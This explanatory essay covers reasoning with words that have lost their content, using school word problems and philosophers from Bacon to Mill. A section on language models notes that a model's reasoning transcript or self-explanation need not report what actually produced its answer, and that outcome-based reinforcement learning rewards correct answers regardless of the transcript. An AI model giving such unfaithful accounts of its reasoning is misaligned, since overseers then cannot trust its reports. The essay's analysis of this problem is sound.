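# When the words used in reasoning stop tracking what they represent

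## What does it mean for words in reasoning to stop tracking their content?

People do much of their reasoning in words, and so do language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A word's content is the thing, fact or meaning it stands for. Words normally keep the same content throughout a piece of reasoning, but a chain of sentences can still follow the rules of grammar, and even of logic, after its words have stopped representing what they did at the start. The conclusion may then be false, or true of something other than what the reasoner had in mind. Drift is the growing mismatch between the words in a piece of reasoning and their content. In the seventeenth century, Leibniz used the term "blind" or "symbolic" thought for thinking with signs while their meaning is out of mind.

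### Thirty-one buses, remainder twelve

A question from a US school test shows the gap on a small scale. It asks how many buses the army needs to take 1,128 soldiers to a training site if each bus holds 36. Dividing 1,128 by 36 gives 31 with a remainder of 12. The remainder represents 12 soldiers who still need a bus, so the answer is 32.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a nationwide survey of what American pupils can do, set this problem in its third mathematics assessment. T. P. Carpenter and three colleagues published the results in the journal *Mathematics Teacher* in 1983, and the shares come from Schoenfeld's *What is Mathematical Proficiency and How Can It Be Assessed?* (2007). The shares in the right-hand column are recalculated for the 70% of pupils who got the division right.

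| Answer | Share of all pupils | Share of those who divided correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 31 remainder 12 | 29% | 41% |
| 31 | 18% | 26% |
| 32 (correct) | 23% | 33% |
| Division done wrongly | 30% | – |

According to Rothstein (2000), in *A Teacher in the Trenches of the Nation's Math Wars*, the pupils were 13-year-olds who took the test in 1982. The number who saw this particular question is less certain. Schoenfeld writes that some 45,000 pupils worked it, but an earlier text of his, quoted at length in Mahajan and Hake's *Is it time for a science counterpart of the Benezet–Berman mathematics teaching …*, gives 45,000 as the sample for the whole exam. Both texts give the same shares.

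Schoenfeld traces the odd answers to the pupils' lessons. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, American classrooms took up "problem solving", mostly by turning sums into short stories, such as one asking how many apples John has left if he had 7 and gave 4 to Mary. Pupils found that they could ignore the story. They picked out the numbers, identified the operation, did the computation and wrote down the result, and this worked almost every time. The same habit leads them to treat the bus problem as just 1,128 divided by 36. The pupils' survey answers about mathematics fit this explanation. *Learning to think mathematically* reports that nine in ten agreed that there is always a rule to follow in solving mathematics problems, and about half agreed that learning mathematics is mostly memorizing.

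Researchers in mathematics education describe the missing step more exactly. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) explains that, in most models in the field, a pupil first builds a "situation model" from the text, a picture of who is where and what has to happen, and then translates it into mathematics. A pupil who takes the shortcut, called direct translation, goes straight from the numbers and keywords to the equation, and so has no picture of the buses to check the result against.

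Still, the shares alone cannot show how any one pupil reasoned, because the same wrong answer can come from different faults in reasoning. Some who wrote "31 remainder 12" may have had no idea what the 12 counted. Others may have known that the number of buses must be whole, but written the remainder because that is how one finishes a division at school. Strohmaier and colleagues allow for such pupils, who see that an answer is senseless but believe that a mathematics problem need not make sense. Another wrong answer, "31", would be right if the question were how many buses will be full.

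### Four failures that look alike

One such fault is that a word has no clear content for the person who uses it. Take a manager who has picked up a term from consultants:

> Mergers that create synergy succeed.
> This merger creates synergy, so it will succeed.

If the manager cannot say what would count as synergy, or how a merger without it would differ, the word is empty as the manager uses it. An economist might mean something definite by the same two sentences, so the emptiness comes from how the manager uses the word. The 12 in the bus answer is empty in the same way for a pupil who cannot say whether it is a number of soldiers, seats or buses.

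Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses within one argument, so that the conclusion does not follow. The textbook case runs:

> Only man is rational, and no woman is a man.
> So no woman is rational.

"Man" means human being in the first clause and male in the next. An argument of this form connects "woman" with "rational" through a third term that both premises share, but these premises share only the spelling of "man".

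The shift is usually less obvious. Rothstein visited a fourth-grade class that was working out how many cases of 24 juice cans it takes to give one can to each of 250 children. One group answered 11 cases, 14 remaining, and the teacher, Nancy Buell, asked whether the remainder was kids or cans. With 10 cases, 10 children go without a can, while 11 cases are enough for everyone, with 14 cans left over. A pupil who keeps writing "the remainder" without deciding whether it means children or cans can reach a wrong number even though each step looks right.

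Words can also be clear, and keep one sense throughout, while nobody checks them against the facts any longer:

> Four planks of 2.5 metres make 10 metres of wood.
> So Steve can cut ten planks of 1 metre from them.

Each 2.5-metre plank yields two one-metre planks and a half-metre offcut. Two offcuts do not make another plank, so Steve gets eight planks from his four, not the ten that multiplying 4 by 2.5 suggests. Strohmaier and colleagues, who take the problem from a 1994 study of pupils, point out that the same multiplication would be right for water, since four 2.5-litre containers do fill ten one-litre bottles. A reasoner who works only from the wording of the problem will miss this difference, because it depends on the fact that water can be combined and offcuts cannot.

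Now suppose that a pupil copies "32" from a neighbour's paper and fills in the working afterwards:

> 1,128 divided by 36 is 31 remainder 12.
> The last 12 soldiers need a bus too, so the army needs 32.

The pupil's words are clear, their sense is steady and the argument is sound, but the pupil didn't get the answer that way. The gap here is between the words and the process that led to the conclusion, whereas for the manager, the arguer about "man" and the plank-cutter, it is between the words and the things they are about. People who complain that someone's reasoning is "just words" may mean either gap, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

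All four failures can occur while every sentence reads well, but they are found in different ways. A careful reader can often expose an equivocation from the text alone by replacing the word with its definition. If "human being" replaces "man" throughout, the clause about women becomes plainly false. To spot the error in the plank argument, a reader must know something about wood. Finding out that "synergy" is empty requires questioning the manager, since the economist's text would be identical. The copied answer is the hardest to catch, because neither the text nor the facts about buses will reveal it. Someone has to find out how the pupil arrived at 32, for instance by changing the neighbour's answer and seeing whether the pupil's changes with it.

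### Why a valid form does not help

Logicians call an argument valid when its form rules out true premises together with a false conclusion. "Every A is B; this is an A; so this is B" is valid whatever A and B are, even if they are nonsense words, as in "Every florp is grundled; this is a florp; so this is grundled." Because validity depends only on form, logic applies to any subject, but for the same reason, checking that an argument is valid can't show whether its words still represent anything.

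The guarantee holds only if A and B each stand for something, and "synergy" in the manager's argument does not. Each must also stand for the same thing wherever it occurs, and "man" does not. The premises must be true as well. The plank argument is valid only if we add the unstated premise that ten metres of wood can always become ten one-metre planks, which is false.

An argument that equivocates only looks valid, because it uses one word with two meanings. An example is "Only man is rational; no woman is a man; therefore no woman is rational." "Man" means human in the first premise and male in the second. The premises are then that every rational being is human and that no woman is male, and nothing follows from them about whether women are rational. Reaching the conclusion would require adding that every human is male. Nobody would accept that premise if they saw it written out, but a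 reader who sees "man" in both places assumes it without noticing.

The arithmetic in the bus problem is correct, since 36 × 31 + 12 = 1,128. The mistake comes afterwards, in the unstated assumption that the number of buses is whatever the division gives. A pupil who rechecked the long division would therefore find nothing wrong.

The pupil copied the 32, so the working is a false account of where it came from, even though the working is valid and its premises are true.

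### How language models write and learn

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words that it handles as single units. Short, common words are often one token, while longer words may split into several. Numbers are handled the same way. As Strohmaier and colleagues describe the writing process, the model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. It draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the list and repeats. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end or when it reaches a length limit. After "three plus two is", the token "five" is very probable. If "minus" replaces "plus", "one" becomes more probable and "five" becomes unlikely.

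Strohmaier and colleagues infer from this that the model does not calculate and has only learned which word usually comes next. That may be right for such a common sum, but it doesn't explain well how a model correctly answers a long sum that appears nowhere in its training text. In their own tests, the most recent models of 2025 were nearly perfect on standard word problems but still had weaknesses when the real-world context was problematic or made no sense.

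Before they answer, many current models write text in which they set out steps, try alternatives and correct themselves. This text is called the reasoning transcript, or chain of thought. The model computes each new token from the tokens before it, so the transcript can affect the answer. For example, a model that has written "12 soldiers left over" can use those words when it works out the number of buses.

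Yet every token also comes out of a large computation inside the model, and the text need not describe that computation. Strohmaier and colleagues describe a model that represents tokens as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and works on those before any word appears. They therefore go too far when they write that in pure token-by-token generation the output itself is the process, with no hidden layer to analyse. But they are right to warn that when a user asks a model how it solved a problem, the model generates more text, and nothing guarantees that the new text describes what happened when it solved the problem.

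A transcript's legibility, or how well an outside reader can follow it, is therefore different from its faithfulness, or how far it reports what actually produced the answer. The copying pupil's working was easy to follow, but it did not report how the pupil got the answer.

Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities. The model first learns to predict each next token in a vast body of text. Developers then commonly apply two further methods, which treat the words of a transcript very differently.

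Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example texts, including examples of reasoning. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token in an example, based on the tokens before it. Specifically, it increases the sum of log *p*(token | all earlier tokens) over the whole text. The model is therefore trained to reproduce every word of the reasoning as well as the final answer.

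Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model for a correct final answer, whatever its transcript says. The main form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each final answer. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Training then increases the average reward by making the token sequences of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable.

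Suppose a model makes three attempts at the bus problem. The first explains that 12 soldiers are still without a bus and answers 32. The second uses "remainder" sometimes for soldiers and sometimes for seats, leaves sentences unfinished, and also answers 32. The third is clearly written but answers "31 remainder 12". Plain outcome-based training rewards the first two equally and gives the third no reward. Supervised fine-tuning on a good worked solution would not reinforce the second attempt, because its wording differs from the example's.

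The model loses its reward when a false belief about buses makes its answer wrong. If the answer is right, the model gets the reward even when its reasoning contains empty words, words that change meaning, or steps that played no part in producing the answer.

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that RLVR permits unbounded language drift and that supervised fine-tuning does not. Language drift is a model's move away from ordinary human language during training, either in style or in what its words mean. Sullivan and Koller identify it by unusual, nonstandard and seemingly nonsensical wording. Such wording is mainly evidence about style, because a transcript in a private shorthand may still use every sign in one fixed sense, and a fluent transcript may change what "remainder" means halfway through.

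## How can a person reason with words that stand for nothing in their mind?

A manager who talks about synergy without knowing what would count as synergy is usually sincere and doesn't notice that the meaning is missing. Philosophers have tried to explain how this is possible since the seventeenth century. Most of them came to think that people do much of their reasoning this way, including much that turns out right. That makes the cases that go wrong harder to explain.

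### Names that come before ideas

In *The New Organon* (1620), Bacon warned of "idols", false notions that occupy the mind and keep it from the truth. He thought the most troublesome were those that come from language, which he called idols of the marketplace because people get their words from dealing with one another. Ordinary speakers settle what a word covers, and they group things by obvious differences. A careful observer may later find that the divisions in nature are different, but he has only the old words to think with, so he returns to the old groups.

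One of Bacon's examples is the word "humid". People applied it to whatever spreads easily around another body, to whatever has no firm shape of its own, and to whatever flows or makes things wet. In one of these senses a flame is humid, in another fine dust is, and in yet another glass is. People learned the word with these senses already mixed together, so anyone who reasoned about "the humid" as if it were one property was likely to equivocate.

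The usual advice is to define one's terms first, as mathematicians do. Bacon thought this wise but not enough for things in nature, because definitions are made of words, which need defining too. At some point the reasoner has to go back to particular cases.

Bacon's account covers words that a whole community uses badly. Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690), considered the individual speaker. He held that a word gets its meaning by standing for an idea in the speaker's mind. The first abuse of words he lists, in Book III, chapter 10, is using them with no clear idea, or no idea at all. Philosophical and religious sects coin some of these words, but he also names "wisdom", "glory" and "grace", common words that many people could not explain if asked.

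Locke traces the habit to childhood. Children learn words easily, often before they have formed the complicated ideas the words stand for, and many never form them later. As adults they use the words their neighbours use, and use them confidently so as not to look ignorant. Locke adds that they are seldom right in such talk but hard to convince that they are wrong, and he compares correcting them to evicting a vagrant who has no home.

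In the fifth chapter of Book IV, Locke extends the point from talk to private thought. He supposes that most people, if not all, reason with words instead of ideas once the ideas are complex. People can and often do have the idea itself in mind when they think about white, sweetness or a triangle, but they usually use the name instead when they think about fortitude or glory. The idea of fortitude has many parts, which most people have put together only roughly, whereas the name is short, definite and quick to come to mind.

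Nearly everyone reasons about complex matters without having in mind the ideas behind the words. If words mean something only through those ideas, as Locke holds, then nearly all such reasoning should be empty. Yet jurors deliberate about intent, and doctors about infection, often with good results. Locke needs a way to distinguish a name that stands in for an idea the speaker could produce from a name with no idea behind it.

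### The thousand-sided figure and the fastest motion

Leibniz had offered an answer six years earlier in a short paper, "Meditations on Knowledge, Truth, and Ideas" (1684). He begins by grading the ways a person can know what a thing is. Someone who remembers a flower too vaguely to recognise it again has an obscure notion of it, and someone who can recognise it has a clear one. A clear notion is still confused if the person cannot list the marks by which he recognises the thing. Sighted people recognise red, for example, but cannot explain it to a blind man. An assayer's notion of gold is distinct, because he can list the marks and tests that distinguish gold from everything like it. If he could also analyse each mark, such as heaviness or colour, in the same way until nothing was left to analyse, his knowledge would be adequate. Leibniz was not sure that humans ever have adequate knowledge,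 though he thought our knowledge of numbers comes close.

The longer an analysis gets, the less of it a person can hold in mind at once. Leibniz's example is the chiliagon, a polygon with a thousand equal sides. When he thinks about it, he does not stop to consider what a side is, what equality is, or that a thousand is the cube of ten. He uses the words with only a dim sense of their meaning. He remembers that he knows what they mean and decides that he need not explain them to himself just now. Leibniz calls this blind thought, and he finds it in algebra, in arithmetic and almost everywhere else.

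A person can reason with a word without thinking of its meaning, provided that they could recall the meaning if needed. But they may misremember having understood it. Leibniz writes that people leave out the explanation of a word "knowing or believing" that they could supply it, and a false belief of this kind feels the same as a true one. They may never have worked out what the words mean, or they may have worked out each word without checking whether the meanings fit together.

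Leibniz uses "the fastest motion" as an example of a phrase whose words are incompatible. Everyone understands "fastest" and "motion", so everyone seems to have an idea of what the phrase means. Suppose that a wheel turns with the fastest motion there is. A nail on its rim, at distance *r* from the centre, moves at speed *ωr*, where *ω* is the rate of turning. If one spoke extends past the rim to a greater distance *R*, its tip moves at *ωR*, which is more than *ωr*, so the nail was not moving with the fastest motion after all. Leibniz concludes that nobody has an idea of a fastest motion, since nobody can have an idea of something impossible.

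Leibniz's proof that there can be no fastest motion assumes that the tip of a longer spoke will always keep pace with the rest of the wheel. Physicists since Einstein have denied this. Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, so there is a fastest motion, and no wheel can turn with its rim at that speed. A safer example would be "the largest whole number", which sounds just as intelligible but is contradictory, because adding one to any whole number gives a larger one. Still, the mistake rather supports Leibniz's general point, since nobody could tell whether "the fastest motion" was consistent by noticing how well they understood it.

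Leibniz applied the same point to an old argument for the existence of God, which Descartes had revived: God is by definition the most perfect being, existence is a perfection, so God exists. Leibniz accepted the conclusion but objected that "most perfect being" might hide a contradiction, as "fastest motion" seemed to, and that one can derive both a conclusion and its opposite from a contradictory definition. As it stands, the argument shows only that God exists if God is possible.

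Leibniz's remedy is to prove that a thing is possible before drawing conclusions from its definition. A nominal definition lists enough marks to distinguish the thing from others, while a real definition also shows that the thing is possible. One way to show this is to break the notion into parts already known to be possible and find no conflict among them. Another is to know how to produce the thing. Anyone who has swung a cord around a peg knows that circles are possible. The third is experience, since whatever exists must be possible. Leibniz would not say whether people can ever complete an analysis, and he conceded that they mostly learn from experience which notions are possible and build others from those. So although his method starts with definitions, it usually ends up relying on experience, much as Bacon's does.

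### Why the drunkard goes back to the tavern

Blind thought can do harm in another way, even when the words are clear and the reasoning is sound. Leibniz introduces this problem through Locke's example of a drunkard in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a dialogue with a spokesman for Locke that he wrote in the early 1700s. The man sees that his health is failing and his money is running out. He admits that these matter more than drink, and between drinking bouts he resolves to stop, but he still goes to the tavern at the usual hour.

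Locke's explanation is that present unease moves people to act, and recognising a greater good does not. The drunkard misses his companions now, but he does not yet hunger for sobriety. Leibniz wanted to keep the older principle that people pursue the greatest good they can detect, so he argued that the drunkard hardly detects it. The man uses the words "health" and "ruin" as someone doing geometry by algebra uses symbols, without looking at the figure. He has only bare words, or at best some faint images, to set against the lively attraction of company. Leibniz called this *psittacisme*, a French word derived from the Greek for parrot. He thought that people usually talk about God, virtue and happiness in the same way, although they have the ideas and could think them through if they took the trouble.

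Locke's explanation can account for a man who vividly pictures his own sickbed and goes out drinking anyway. Leibniz would have to answer that the picture was still too faint. Unless he can measure faintness by something other than what the man does next, no case could count against his explanation.

Leibniz recommends that teachers make real goods and evils as vivid as they can, and that adults who missed that education look for enlightened pleasures to set against the harmful ones. A lover can go on a voyage, and others can take up gardening. But nobody can keep everything vivid all the time, so Leibniz also recommends a standing rule of waiting for the findings of reason and then following them, even when they are present only as blind thoughts. This rule makes sense even though he blames blind thought for the trouble, because the drunkard's words still stand for something true that he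 once worked out, and they only lack the force to move him. He should therefore obey them, while someone with a proof about the fastest motion should look at the words again.

### A habit in place of an idea

For Leibniz, a word used in blind thought is backed by an explanation the thinker could give. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that it is backed by a habit instead. He was addressing Berkeley's puzzle about general words. "Triangle" applies to triangles of every shape, but nobody can picture a triangle with no particular shape, or all triangles at once. Hume concluded that every idea is of some particular thing, and that a word becomes general through how people use it.

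A person notices that several things resemble one another and calls them all by the same name. After enough repetition, hearing the name brings to mind an idea of one of them and makes the person ready to think of the others when needed. Hume says the others are present "only in power". Suppose the word "triangle" makes a listener picture an equilateral one, and the speaker claims that the three angles of a triangle are equal to each other. The claim is true of the pictured triangle, but the listener immediately thinks of triangles with unequal sides and sees that the claim is false.

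The missing content does no harm as long as the habit works. Hume points out that nobody has an adequate idea of a thousand, only the power to produce one by way of tens, and that nobody feels the lack when doing sums. He thought that people also seldom spell out to themselves everything involved in words like "government", "church", "negotiation" and "conquest". Yet if someone says that in war the weaker side always resorts to conquest, when he should have said negotiation, his listeners hear the absurdity immediately.

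On this account, reasoning goes wrong when the counterexample doesn't come to mind. Hume says false reasoning often arises this way, mostly with ideas that are abstruse and have many parts. He says very little about why the habit should be weaker with such ideas.

### How nonsense gets past its own author

George Campbell, a Scottish minister and philosopher, tried to explain this in *The Philosophy of Rhetoric* (1776). He tells of a bishop who asked the Spanish poet Lope de Vega to explain one of the poet's own sonnets, which the bishop had often read but never understood. Lope de Vega read it several times and admitted that he did not understand it either. Campbell found it less surprising that readers miss nonsense, since anyone's attention can slip, than that an intelligent author does, since an author is supposed to have thought about what he wrote.

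He first argues that people must have some way of taking in sentences besides calling up and comparing the ideas the words stand for, contrary to the common view of understanding. Nonsense does fool people, which could not happen if this were the only way. The ideas would not come, and readers would realize they had not understood, just as they do with a quotation in a language they don't know.

Campbell's answer is that people can rely on the connections words form with one another. Things are related in the world, by likeness or by cause and effect for example, and experience connects words with things. Because fire and smoke go together, the words "fire" and "smoke" become associated too. Conversation strengthens these associations because speakers mention related things together, and grammar strengthens them by expressing similar relations with similar endings and constructions. A fluent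 speaker ends up with a network of words that roughly copies the relations among things. He can feel from the words alone that "the weaker have recourse to conquest" is wrong, before thinking about any war.

The feeling that a word is being used wrongly also prompts a speaker to check the sentence. On familiar subjects, he has met nearly every normal use of a word, so he notices an odd one at once. He doubts it, so he considers the things the words stand for and finds out whether the sentence means anything. On unfamiliar or abstract subjects, he has no firm sense of what is normal, so nothing strikes him as odd and he never checks.

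Campbell picks out several kinds of writing in which this is likely, including writing that piles up metaphors. He mentions an author who described the mind as a country and gave it caverns, wastes and wildernesses without considering whether anything in a mind corresponds to them. These words have a precise meaning when applied to a country but none when applied to a mind, and a reader who expects a figure of speech assumes that they have a deeper meaning.

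Politics and criticism are risky subjects because they depend on words like "constitution", "power" and "symmetry", whose meanings are complicated and unsettled. A writer can slide from one sense of such a word to another until he uses it in a way that makes no sense. Campbell observes that the danger is greater when the senses are close together, because a jump between unrelated senses is easy to notice. He expects the most nonsense in metaphysics and theology, where words are most general. The more things a word rightly applies to, the harder it is to notice when it is misapplied, just as a foreigner is harder to spot in a crowd than in a small group.

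In Campbell's account, familiarity protects people from talking nonsense about weather or neighbours, but it can also mislead them. He says that people who are very used to certain terms, such as the favourite phrases of some religious groups, can hardly avoid imagining that they understand them, whether or not the terms mean anything. Both claims can hold if there are two kinds of familiarity. A farmer has used "drought" in front of dry fields, so his sense of what goes with the word comes partly from the fields. A disciple who has met a phrase only in sermons has an equally strong sense of what goes with it, but that sense comes entirely from other phrases. This would also explain why an author can miss his own nonsense, since he has spent more time with his phrases than anyone else.

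Campbell's extreme case is the scholastic disputant, who had practised the forms of argument so long that he could defend any position on a subject he knew nothing about. Some people built this skill into devices. Ramon Llull, a medieval Majorcan, inscribed subjects, predicates and forms of question on concentric circles, which he turned to produce questions and answers. Athanasius Kircher later made a box of compartments for a similar purpose. Quirinus Kuhlmann, who Campbell notes was promoting a machine of his own, wrote to Kircher that without the box a boy could answer nothing, and with it he could only repeat words like a parrot.

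### Concepts that no longer lead back to experience

Campbell treats the network of words as a copy of relations among things, but he says less about people who extend the network by reasoning, adding new terms defined through old ones. Schopenhauer was concerned with this kind of reasoning. He distinguishes a concept from a word, which is a mere sound that fades as soon as someone has spoken it. But people need the word to keep the concept and to be clearly conscious of it, as he explains in *On the Doctrine of Abstract or Rational Cognition*. He also did not want anyone to give up concepts, since a person can deliberate only by acting on them instead of on the impression of the moment.

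Concepts get all their content from perception. A person forms one by leaving out some of what he has perceived, then forms a wider one by leaving out more, so wider concepts have less content. In the supplements to *The World as Will and Idea*, Schopenhauer compares the mind to a bank, with perceptions as the cash in its safe and concepts as the notes it issues. To be sound, the bank must have enough cash to pay out on any note. A thinker who combines very wide concepts, such as "the finite" and "the infinite" or "being" and "non-being", may be reasoning with concepts backed only by other concepts. Schopenhauer accused the ancient philosopher Proclus and the school of his contemporary Schelling of doing this.

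The comparison with a bank explains why the trouble can go unnoticed for so long, since people seldom ask a bank for all its cash. It is less helpful in explaining what would count as paying out for a word. For "horse", it might be the memory of a horse. No single perception will do for "a thousand sides", "infection" or "intent", and Schopenhauer's critic may fairly ask how long and indirect the route from word back to perception can be.

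Husserl gave a more exact account of that route. In the *Logical Investigations* (1900–1901), he distinguished meaning something from perceiving or picturing it. Someone in a windowless room who hears that there is a blackbird on the lawn understands the statement. He means the bird and the lawn, though he sees neither and need not picture them. Husserl calls such a meaning empty. It still determines what would fulfil it, and if the man goes outside and finds the bird as he had meant it, his perception fulfils the meaning. Most of what people say and hear is empty in this sense, so the word is not a criticism here, as it was when applied to "synergy".

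This leads Husserl to a different verdict on Leibniz's contradictory phrases. He holds that "round square" has a meaning, and that because we grasp it, we can see that nothing will ever fulfil it. "Abracadabra" has no meaning. Campbell had made nearly the same distinction for whole sentences. "Three and two make seven" is absurd, since we understand it and know it to be false, whereas nobody can call nonsense either true or false. Leibniz missed this distinction when he said that we have no idea of the fastest motion. A person who reasons about a round square needs a proof that no such thing can exist, but a person who reasons with "abracadabra" has nothing to prove until the word is given a meaning.

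Husserl's late essay "The Origin of Geometry" (1936) examines what happens to meanings over generations. In his reconstruction, the first geometers started from practical measuring and shaping, and saw for themselves why their first propositions held. They put these propositions into words, and then into writing. A later reader can accept the sentences, understand them passively and derive further sentences from them without ever repeating the original insight. Husserl calls this repetition "reactivation". He thought adults constantly give in to what he called the seduction of language, as more and more of their talking and reading relies on association alone.

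A geometry student can deduce theorems correctly without any insight into the axioms. Husserl complained that teachers substitute drawn figures for the thinking that first produced the concepts. Geometry can keep working this way for centuries, and engineers can rely on it, even when hardly anyone can say what its basic terms originally meant. Husserl wanted scientists to fix one meaning for each expression and remain able to trace it back to its source, though he admitted that no individual could retrace the whole chain.

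### An image, a definition or a skill

These writers all describe people who use words without having their content in mind, but they disagree about what those people still need for their reasoning to be about anything. Schopenhauer required a link to perception, which in simple cases is an image. Leibniz required a definition that contains no contradiction. Hume and Campbell relied on a practised ability to use the word correctly and to notice when someone else misuses it. A few of their own cases show that a person can meet one of these requirements without meeting another.

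| Word or phrase, and its user | Image | Consistent definition | Correct use in new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thousand-sided figure", a geometer | A blur of many sides | Yes | Yes |
| "Red", a person with normal sight | Yes | Cannot give one | Yes |
| "Largest whole number", a beginner | Perhaps a long row of digits | No | No |
| A term of the schools, a trained disputant | None | Learnt by rote | Only among other words |

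Mental images explain this poorly. The geometer reasons without an adequate image, and the beginner has one that doesn't help him, because it hides the fact that the row of digits can always grow. Schopenhauer could reply that the geometer's understanding of sides and counting originally came from perception. That is plausible, but a claim about the concept's origin does not show that the geometer has a picture in mind now.

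Definitions are more useful for exposing the beginner's mistake than for explaining the success with "red". Leibniz allowed that people know colours clearly without being able to list the marks that distinguish them. The disputant is a harder case for him, because someone can memorise a consistent definition and still be unable to recognise a single instance of what it defines.

Correct use comes closest to fitting all four, and Wittgenstein later made the ability to go on correctly central to his account of understanding. But the disputant can also go on fluently and by the rules, as long as each new case is another sentence. The skill must also extend to things, so that a person can pick them out, tell them apart, and see that this triangle is a counterexample and that one is not.

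Husserl would say that even this is too little. A surveyor may apply the formula for the area of a triangle to every field in the county without ever having seen why it holds. His word "area" still represents the ground he measures, and he could show anyone which ground. But he lacks the reason for trusting the formula on a field unlike any he has tried, which is a real problem but a different one from using a word that represents nothing.

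The manager who talks about synergy might pass two of these tests. If a colleague asks for a picture, the manager can imagine two offices becoming one. If she asks for a definition, the manager can recite the one the consultants gave, which may even be consistent. But the manager has trouble when she describes two past mergers and asks which of them had synergy.

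## When is it safe to reason with symbols without attending to their meaning?

The manager's trouble with "synergy" might suggest that people should keep the meaning of their words in mind whenever they reason. Algebra suggests otherwise. Take the equation

3*x* + 5 = 26.

Subtracting 5 from both sides of 3*x* + 5 = 26 gives 3*x* = 21, and dividing both sides by 3 gives *x* = 7. The *x* may stand for the price of a ticket or the age of a child, and someone who has forgotten which can still solve the equation. Picturing the child at every step would only slow the work down.

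The steps are safe because they follow rules that hold whatever the numbers are. Two equal numbers stay equal if you subtract 5 from both or divide both by 3. So any value of *x* that makes the first line true also makes the other two true.

An interpretation assigns each sign something to stand for. A rule preserves truth over a range of interpretations if every interpretation in that range that makes its premises true also makes its conclusion true. A reasoner can safely ignore what the signs stand for when every rule they use preserves truth over a range that includes the intended interpretation, and that interpretation stays the same throughout. Then, if the starting premises are true, every line derived from them is also true, however long the reasoning is.

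Whether a rule for manipulating symbols preserves truth depends on what the symbols stand for. Dividing by 3 works for ordinary numbers but not for hours on a clock face. Suppose a machine starts at twelve o'clock, runs for three equal shifts and stops when the clock shows nine. Someone who writes 3*x* = 9 and divides will conclude that each shift lasted 3 hours. But three 7-hour shifts would also end at nine o'clock, and so would three 11-hour shifts. The equation looks the same as in ordinary algebra, so only a person who remembers that the numbers stand for clock positions can tell that the rule doesn't apply.

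Nor does the condition guarantee that the first line is true, or that anyone reads the last one correctly, as the bus problem showed.

### Counters at a card table

Leibniz had noticed that people use blind thought in arithmetic and algebra. Berkeley used this observation to defend ordinary language. In the introduction to his *Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), he compared most words in reading and conversation to the letters in algebra. Each letter stands for a particular quantity, but a person can calculate correctly without thinking of that quantity at every step.

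Berkeley developed the idea in the seventh dialogue of *Alciphron* (1732), whose title character is a freethinker trying to show that Christian doctrine is meaningless. Alciphron assumes that every significant word suggests an idea, a theory of meaning that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to George Berkeley* calls Lockean. When he sets aside the word "grace" and looks for the idea behind it, he finds none, so he concludes that nobody can believe anything about grace.

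His opponent Euphranor asks him about the counters that card players use in place of money. The players don't need to think of a sum of money each time a counter changes hands. They only have to agree on its value at the start and pay out at that value at the end. Likewise, a clerk adding a column of pounds, shillings and pence doesn't need to think of coins at each step. Euphranor infers that a word can be significant without bringing an idea to mind, as long as the speaker could supply the idea if asked.

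Counters can be added safely without thinking about what they stand for, as long as each keeps the same value. Five counters and three counters make eight, so if each stands for a shilling, five shillings and three shillings make eight. If a player changed the value of a counter halfway through the evening, the counters would still add up to eight, but they would no longer stand for eight shillings. Equivocation is the same error with words, where a word changes meaning partway through an argument.

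Euphranor then asks Alciphron to think of force by itself, apart from any moving body and any effect. Alciphron closes his eyes and tries for a few minutes, then gives up. Yet people reason about force successfully. If two ropes pull on a ring at right angles, one with a force of 3 units and the other with a force of 4, the combined pull is 5, the length of the diagonal of a rectangle with sides 3 and 4. Engineers use this rule to build machines. Euphranor argues that if people can legitimately use "force" without having an idea of it, they may be able to use "grace" that way too.

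"Force" and "grace" are less alike than Berkeley's argument needs. Anyone can test the rule for combining forces by hanging weights on strings tied to a ring and seeing whether the ring moves along the diagonal, and the rule could fail. Euphranor says that grace, as an object of faith, may influence a believer's life by attacking bad habits and supporting good ones, but belief in grace could do that even if the doctrine were false. Berkeley thought that words can do more than convey ideas, such as guide action and stir emotion. His argument defeats Alciphron's claim that a word without an idea must be empty, but it leaves open whether "grace" describes anything.

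His boldest example is the square root of a negative number. No ordinary number gives a negative result when multiplied by itself, so there seems to be nothing for √−1 to stand for, yet algebra makes good use of it. The Italian algebraist Rafael Bombelli had shown how in the sixteenth century. For the equation *x*³ = 15*x* + 4, the standard formula gives

*x* = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121).

Bombelli calculated with √−1 as if it were a number and found that the two cube roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1. They add up to 4, which solves the equation, since 64 = 60 + 4.

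Bombelli was taking a risk, because nobody could yet interpret √−1 or show which rules preserved truth for it. The rule √*a* × √*b* = √(*ab*), for example, holds for positive numbers but fails for √−1. It gives √−1 × √−1 = √1 = 1, but the answer has to be −1, because √−1 is by definition something whose square is −1. Bombelli could trust his result, 4, only because he could check it in the original equation. Around 1800, mathematicians found a way to interpret such numbers as points on a plane, and could then prove which rules were safe.

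### Where Mill drew the line

Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), also called the symbols of algebra "counters", but he thought admirers of algebra were wrong to want all language to become more like *x* and *y*. In Book IV, chapter VI, he advised people to make their language as mechanical as possible where they can safely reason mechanically, and everywhere else to make it as hard as possible to use words without thinking of what they mean.

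Algebra is safe, on his account, because it uses very few general principles, such as "equals added to equals make equals", and these hold for all magnitudes. People can therefore turn every application of them into a technical rule. Geometry is different because a theorem about right-angled triangles is no use to someone who has forgotten whether the triangle has a right angle, so the geometer must keep the figure in mind until the problem has become an equation.

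For most other subjects, Mill's reason is that general truths hold only if nothing interferes. Consider this argument:

> Things that people let go of fall to the ground.
> Ann has let go of this balloon, so it will fall to the ground.

The sentence "If you let go of an object, it falls" is a good guide to stones and cups, but "If you let go of a helium balloon, it rises" is also true. Gravity pulls on the balloon, but the surrounding air pushes it up harder. Nobody can discover that by studying the two sentences. The reasoner has to think about balloons, and check in each new case whether some other cause is at work.

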